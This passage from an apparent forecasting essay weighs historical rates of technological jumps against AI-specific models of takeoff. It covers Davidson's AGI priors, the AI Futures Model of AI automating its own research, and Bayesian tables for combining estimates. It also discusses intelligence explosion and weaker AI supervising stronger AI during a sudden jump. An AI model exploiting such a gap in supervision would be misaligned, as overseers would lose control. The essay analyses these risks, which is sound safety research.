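ARC-AGI-3 doesn't quite fit that explanation. On the simplest S-curve, each extra point on the index should multiply the odds of solving a puzzle by the same factor. That factor was about 2.0 per point from Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March, to Opus 5, about 1.3 from Opus 5 to Astra, and about 1.1 from Astra to Fable 5.2, which scored 79%. Judging by the later results, the jump to Opus 5 was larger than the gain in general capability would suggest. Developers may have worked on this kind of task once the test was public, or the new models may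 have had some specific skill that helps on it.

Even this leap is small when measured in years of progress. Astra added 32.5 percentage points in the six weeks after Opus 5. Scores had risen by about 30 points in the four months before Opus 5, so Astra is only about three months ahead of the trend. A perfect score would have put it only eight months ahead.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expects many more sudden gains of this kind. His example is the rise in mathematical ability when models began to use more computing power on each answer. He thinks extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but badly for tasks it can't do yet, where a straight line through near-zero scores may put success decades away. His argument is compatible with a smooth index because, as Grace suggests, jumpy narrow trends may average out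 into a smooth broad one. The average is then a poor guide for someone worried about a particular ability.

A single model's overall score averages uneven results across subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall, 170 on the mathematics tests and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Fable 5.2's results are also uneven. thezvi takes its large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work, as proof that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. But Fable 5.2 barely beat Opus 5.5 on several other tests and did worse on a few.

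A jump in any of these scores can also occur without a jump in useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI can finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. He attributes the gap to how test tasks are selected, which favours work that a computer can mark as right or wrong. If he is right, AI's test scores could jump long before its performance on messier work does, and a jump in that work could come when the index shows nothing unusual.

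## Takeoff models and the weight they give to history

Most formal models of AI takeoff leave out the historical rate of jumps. They use other historical evidence instead, sometimes from samples of fewer than ten events.

### Breakthroughs, missing gears and spare hardware

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tried to put the main disagreements about AI risk into one large diagram, in which each node is a hypothesis and the links show how one hypothesis affects the probability of another. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes how the project treats takeoff. The central event is the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information work that people do.

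The project's discontinuity module covers reasons why AI might leap to HLMI, or from HLMI to something far more capable. For the leap to HLMI, it matters whether the hardware or the software is ready last. If it's hardware, a jump requires that an AI with slightly too little computing power be much less capable than one with enough. If it's software, a jump can happen in two ways. The last step may be a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. The project's example is emulating a whole human brain, where getting 99% of the way presumably gives far less than 99% of the ability. Or there may be so few breakthroughs left that the last one covers much of the remaining distance.

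The project planned to define "few" using AI's own history. It counts about three major paradigms so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and maybe ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. "Few" means at most two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs, and "intermediate" means three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs.

The module treats the remaining breakthroughs as roughly equal in size, so the last of 20 would cover about a twentieth of the distance. Real steps are much less even. On the Epoch index, the largest of the 17 gains up to Fable 5 made up 18% of the total, three times an equal share. So a long list of remaining breakthroughs makes a big final step less likely but doesn't rule it out.

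In this model, spare hardware can make a jump much bigger, but it can't cause one by itself. If AI approaches HLMI gradually, developers can use up the spare hardware gradually too. But if a jump happens for some other reason, the new system can suddenly use all the spare hardware.

None of these inputs is the share of past technologies that jumped. A separate module compares AI with human evolution and past cultural transitions, and its conclusions about how hard it is to improve intelligence affect the estimated number of breakthroughs. History can therefore change the answer, but only as evidence about how AI progress works. The 12 of 38 figure would also be hard to use as an input, because the project defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump in AI capabilities and gives no size in years.

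*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also raises the problem Yudkowsky pointed out, that a model's usefulness can jump while its test score stays on trend.

### What two revolutions can support

For economic growth after HLMI, the project does start from a historical base rate. It assumes the economy will switch to a new, faster exponential trend unless AI sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes extremely fast. It estimates the size of the speed-up in growth largely from two earlier transitions, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. On that evidence alone, the project would expect the economy to double every few days or weeks. It then adjusts this estimate for how easy it seems to improve AI further.

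Two past speed-ups in economic growth can settle little about the next one. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about 8.9 times while people lived by foraging. If that phase lasted two million years, each doubling took about 225,000 years on average. Farming economies doubled in very roughly 1,000 years, and the modern economy doubles in about 20. The two speed-ups are then roughly 225-fold and 50-fold, with a geometric mean of about 106. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks.

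The foraging phase could instead have begun 200,000 years ago. The first speed-up would then be only about 22-fold, and the same calculation would give seven months.

If the first pair of figures is exact and speed-ups follow a lognormal distribution, the standard 50% prediction interval for a third speed-up runs from about 29-fold to 390-fold, which means a doubling time between 19 days and eight months. That is still somewhat informative. The 95% interval is absurdly wide, running from a slowdown by a factor of more than 100,000 to a speed-up by a factor of more than a billion, because with two observations the multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution is 12.7.

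A forecaster can get a similar answer without assuming any distribution. If the two past speed-ups and the next one are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has a one in three chance of falling between 50 and 225.

The same two transitions can say something about timing. By Hanson's estimates the foraging phase lasted 8.9 doublings and the farming phase 7.5, and the industrial phase has lasted about ten so far. Suppose that each phase has a constant but unknown chance of ending per unit of growth, and give that rate the usual uninformative prior. The chance that the present phase survives another *x* doublings is then

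(26.4/(26.4 + *x*))²

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed. This gives a 14% chance that the phase ends within two doublings, or about 40 years. But the 95% interval for the end runs from a third of a doubling to 141 doublings, which at the present pace is anywhere from seven years to 2,800.

Even the sample size of two is open to dispute. Some economists and forecasters see the Industrial Revolution as the latest stretch of one long acceleration, in which case there may be no separate transitions to count. By one estimate, Britain's economy was already growing by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, fast enough to double roughly every 120 years.

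### Davidson's prior for the arrival of AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses thin historical evidence to address a different question, when AGI will arrive. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into it and that nobody has built AGI yet.

The simplest approach treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, and starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20%. Davidson rejects this approach because the same prior would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten.

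He therefore chooses the first-trial probability himself. If it is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. A high *v* means more confidence in the starting value. He prefers a *v* between 0.5 and 1.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and *v* = 1, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, the yearly chances of failure multiply to

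(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379

which leaves a 4.2% chance of success. Without the 64 failures the figure would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. So six decades without AGI hardly change the forecast, and nearly everything depends on the 1/300.

That number comes from four reference classes. The most relevant, in Davidson's view, is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and gets estimates of 1/300 to 1/50, depending on how far he corrects for having listed only successes. Unsolved mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, but he doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. Applying the same method to every transformative technology that scientists are working on would predict too many successes unless the first-trial probability is below roughly 1/100. The last class, developments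 that transformed work and society, gives an upper limit of 1/130, assuming there have been two. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036.

He also counts trials by research effort or computing power. Both were growing fast, so more trials fit into the same years, and his overall estimate rises to 8%.

An obvious criticism is that the chance of inventing something isn't the same every year. In an online discussion of the model, a critic pointed out that thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing a light bulb. Early attempts at an invention have almost no chance, and success becomes likely once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter answered that Edison's search for a filament was a long series of similar trials, but the critic replied that this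 search was only the final part of a much longer effort.

Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but replies that it makes little difference after a few decades. He tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after 20 to 50 years the results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are close because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain and has to allow for there being only one. A forecaster who knows that several remain gets a much lower probability. In one of Davidson's variants, each step has the 50% first-trial probability that gave 20% by 2036. If three independent steps remain, the chance that all three succeed by then is 20% cubed, or 0.8%.

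Neither version gives the probability of a jump, because AGI could arrive through gradual progress. To estimate the chance of a jump to AGI by 2036, a forecaster would have to multiply 4.2% by the probability that AGI, if it arrives by then, comes through a jump. If that probability is 10%, the result is about 0.4%.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates how AI takes over AI research. It first extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI can replace a leading project's entire coding staff, adjusting for changes in computing power, staffing and AI assistance. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers' skill at choosing experiments and learning from them ("taste"). In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

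The model's developers don't describe a historical jump rate among its inputs. To estimate how fast research taste improves, they use data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various other measures. Corrections in January 2026 made the forecast takeoff slightly slower but didn't add a historical jump rate.

The developers come close to the idea in two places. One of them wonders whether to model new AI paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the METR trend, which would be a hazard much like those AI Impacts published. They also mention a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. One way to quantify this is to give a trend of age *t* a probability of *s*/(*t* + *s*) of ending within *s* years. A seven-year-old trend would have a 59% chance of ending within ten years. This is far above the 1% to 3% chance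 per decade of a large robust jump, because trends can also end by slowing down or by speeding up a little.

The developers also adjust the results by judgement. One of them gives a 30% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, up from the model's 26%, and a 60% chance within three years, up from 43%. His main reasons are that the model leaves out automated chip design and production, and that AI projects could switch to research that needs less computing power. He doesn't adjust towards any historical frequency.

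Less formal forecasts still draw on general experience of technology. In a 2025 forum debate about sudden takeoff, a commenter expected a fairly continuous one because of how current AI systems have progressed, the importance of computing power, and the fact that people usually get a bad version of any technology before a good one. The commenter put the chance of a sudden jump before AI can fully automate AI research at about 10%. This figure can't be compared with Sempere's 10% for jumps of a hundred years, because the commenter's jump only had to equal two years of AI progress.

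### Fast takeoff without a jump

The final stage of the AI Futures Model shows why a jump rate can't determine how fast takeoff will be. Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes a year and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take 3.2 years. All later doublings, however many there were, would fit into the next five weeks if nothing stopped them. Progress would be this fast without a jump, because every advance would stay on the curve.

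The developers think such acceleration is possible but not the most likely case. In their median simulation, if research taste alone improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

AI Impacts' unit almost completely hides this kind of takeoff. If researchers recognise that an AI trend follows a curve like the hyperbola for warship sizes, and that curve becomes vertical in three years, no advance can be more than three years ahead of the trend.

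The classic argument for a very fast takeoff is that an AI above human level in every relevant skill could improve its own design, and the improved version could do so even better. This gives a condition under which progress would be very fast, but leaves open how the pace changes before then. AI that helps research a little may well come first, followed by AI that speeds it up a lot, and then AI that speeds it up enormously. Progress would then accelerate steadily on the way to human level and, other things being equal, get there sooner than if all the help arrived at the end.

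Predicting a discontinuity as well as an intelligence explosion requires the extra claim that self-improvement starts abruptly, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. The historical rate of discontinuities bears on this extra claim. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises Yudkowsky as expecting both an intelligence explosion and a jump around human level, and Christiano as expecting the explosion without the jump.

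Whether a takeoff is continuous or includes a jump matters for safety even if both take the same time. In a continuous takeoff, people could use each AI to help supervise a slightly stronger one, though perhaps very quickly. At a jump, the supervisor could be far weaker than the system it supervises. A low rate of jumps is therefore some reassurance that this method could work, but not that governments will have enough time to respond.

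### When the starting probability matters

To estimate how likely a jump is, a forecaster can start with a probability based on past jumps and multiply its odds by the strength of the AI-specific evidence, as in the 2021 dispute. The table uses four starting probabilities from the earlier estimates and three strengths of evidence.

| Historical prior | Odds × 1 | Odds × 5 | Odds × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
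| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.3% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 35.7% | 84.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 68.2% | 95.5% |

With weak evidence, the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior. With moderate evidence, at a factor of 5, forecasts still range from 1% to 68% depending on the prior, and that gap in percentage points is more than twice as wide as the gap between the priors. Even at a factor of 50, someone who began at 0.2% thinks a jump is unlikely, while someone who began at 10% is fairly sure of one.

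Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government would prepare for a jump if the chance were above 5%. It should prepare under every prior if the factor is 50, and under all but the lowest if the factor is 5. With no AI-specific evidence, whether it should prepare depends only on the prior.

Evidence can also bring all four estimates close together, but only if it is extremely strong. Multiplying the odds by 5,000 raises even the 0.2% prior to 91%, while dividing them by 50 lowers all four estimates to below 1%.

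The top and bottom rows also cover different periods. The 0.2% is AI Impacts' pooled yearly rate over ten years, and the 2% is close to the rate per decade when Sempere's 24% is spread over 150 years. The 10% and 30% refer to a whole history or to an undefined period. For the next decade alone, the range is about 0.2% to 3%, and multiplying the odds by 5 raises it to 1% to 13%. Agreeing on the period would therefore reduce the disagreement more than a better count of old technologies would.

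### Mixing history with a model

Some forecasters would rather average. If *h* is the historical estimate, *m* comes from a model of AI and *w* is the weight on history, the mixture is

*p* = *w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

The next table uses an invented model estimate of 40%.

| Weight on history | *h* = 0.2% | *h* = 2% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
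| 90% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 13.0% |

Here the exact historical rate hardly matters unless it gets most of the weight. At equal weights, raising *h* from 0.2% to 2% adds less than one percentage point to the combined probability. The choice of *w* matters much more, and the historical data can't determine it.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead makes the result sensitive to differences between small rates. With equal weights, 40% and 2% give 10.4%, while 40% and 0.2% give 3.5%. Ordinary averaging makes sense if the two numbers come from rival accounts, so that either AI is an ordinary technology or the model describes it correctly. Multiplying the odds is better if the model's reasons are extra evidence about a technology for which the forecaster already has a prior.

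A forecaster who uses a mixture should update *w* as evidence comes in. Davidson illustrates this with a button that has either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound when pressed, depending on a coin flip. The chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. If that press is silent, the 80% setting becomes much less likely, and the chance of a pop on the next press drops to about 14%. Someone who kept the weights at 50:50 would give inconsistent answers and could lose money on a series of bets.

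Suppose a model implies a 10% chance of a jump each year and history implies 0.2%. After five years without a jump, a forecaster who gave the two equal weight at the start should put 63% of the weight on history. This update is valid only if the jump could have shown up in those five years, and a hundred-year jump on the Epoch index could not have.

### Should the historical rate count for much?

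One reason to give history real weight is that stories about the future are easy to find convincing. Suppose persuasive stories about a coming jump precede 90% of actual jumps, but are also told about 30% of technologies that progress smoothly. Hearing such a story should then only triple the odds of a jump, raising a 2% probability to about 6%. The story would multiply the odds by 50 only if fewer than 2% of smooth technologies attracted one.

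This check can go too far. The forecast of the ICBM jump, for example, was based on physics, and averaging it with a low base rate would have made it worse. The historical rate is most useful against arguments that sound good but lack comparable support from physics or measurements. Most arguments about a threshold for general intelligence still seem to be of that kind.

A shared prior also helps people see where they disagree. If two forecasters start from the same figure and end far apart, they must disagree about the AI evidence. But they first have to agree on what counts as a jump and over what period. The participants in the 2021 dispute hadn't done so when they compared 5% with 24%.

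The main objection to using the historical rate is that it counts jumps worth a hundred years of earlier progress in records such as ship size, while the worry about AI is a leap worth months or years of very fast progress, or acceleration without any leap. I think this objection is mostly right about the published numbers. Until someone remeasures the old trends in a unit that also suits fast ones, the rate is best used only for claims that one project will suddenly leave everyone else far behind, because those resemble the old jumps.

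The width of the interval doesn't matter for a single yes-or-no forecast, as we saw with the hierarchical model, although others object that the interval is too wide to be useful. A more serious problem is that different reasonable methods give different means, and no formula for the interval's width accounts for this disagreement.

Counting the same evidence twice is harder to avoid. The commenter who expected a continuous takeoff had already drawn on general experience of technology, so averaging that forecast with a historical rate would count that experience twice. Suppose a forecaster would give a jump a 60% chance on AI evidence alone, but lowers this to 40% after thinking about past technologies. Averaging the 40% equally with a 2% base rate gives 21%, which counts the past technologies twice. Averaging the 60% with the base rate instead gives 31%.

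In principle, the solution is to ask experts how much more probable the AI evidence is if a jump is coming than if one isn't, rather than how probable they think a jump is. But someone who has spent years comparing AI with the atomic bomb can't easily say what they would have concluded without that comparison.
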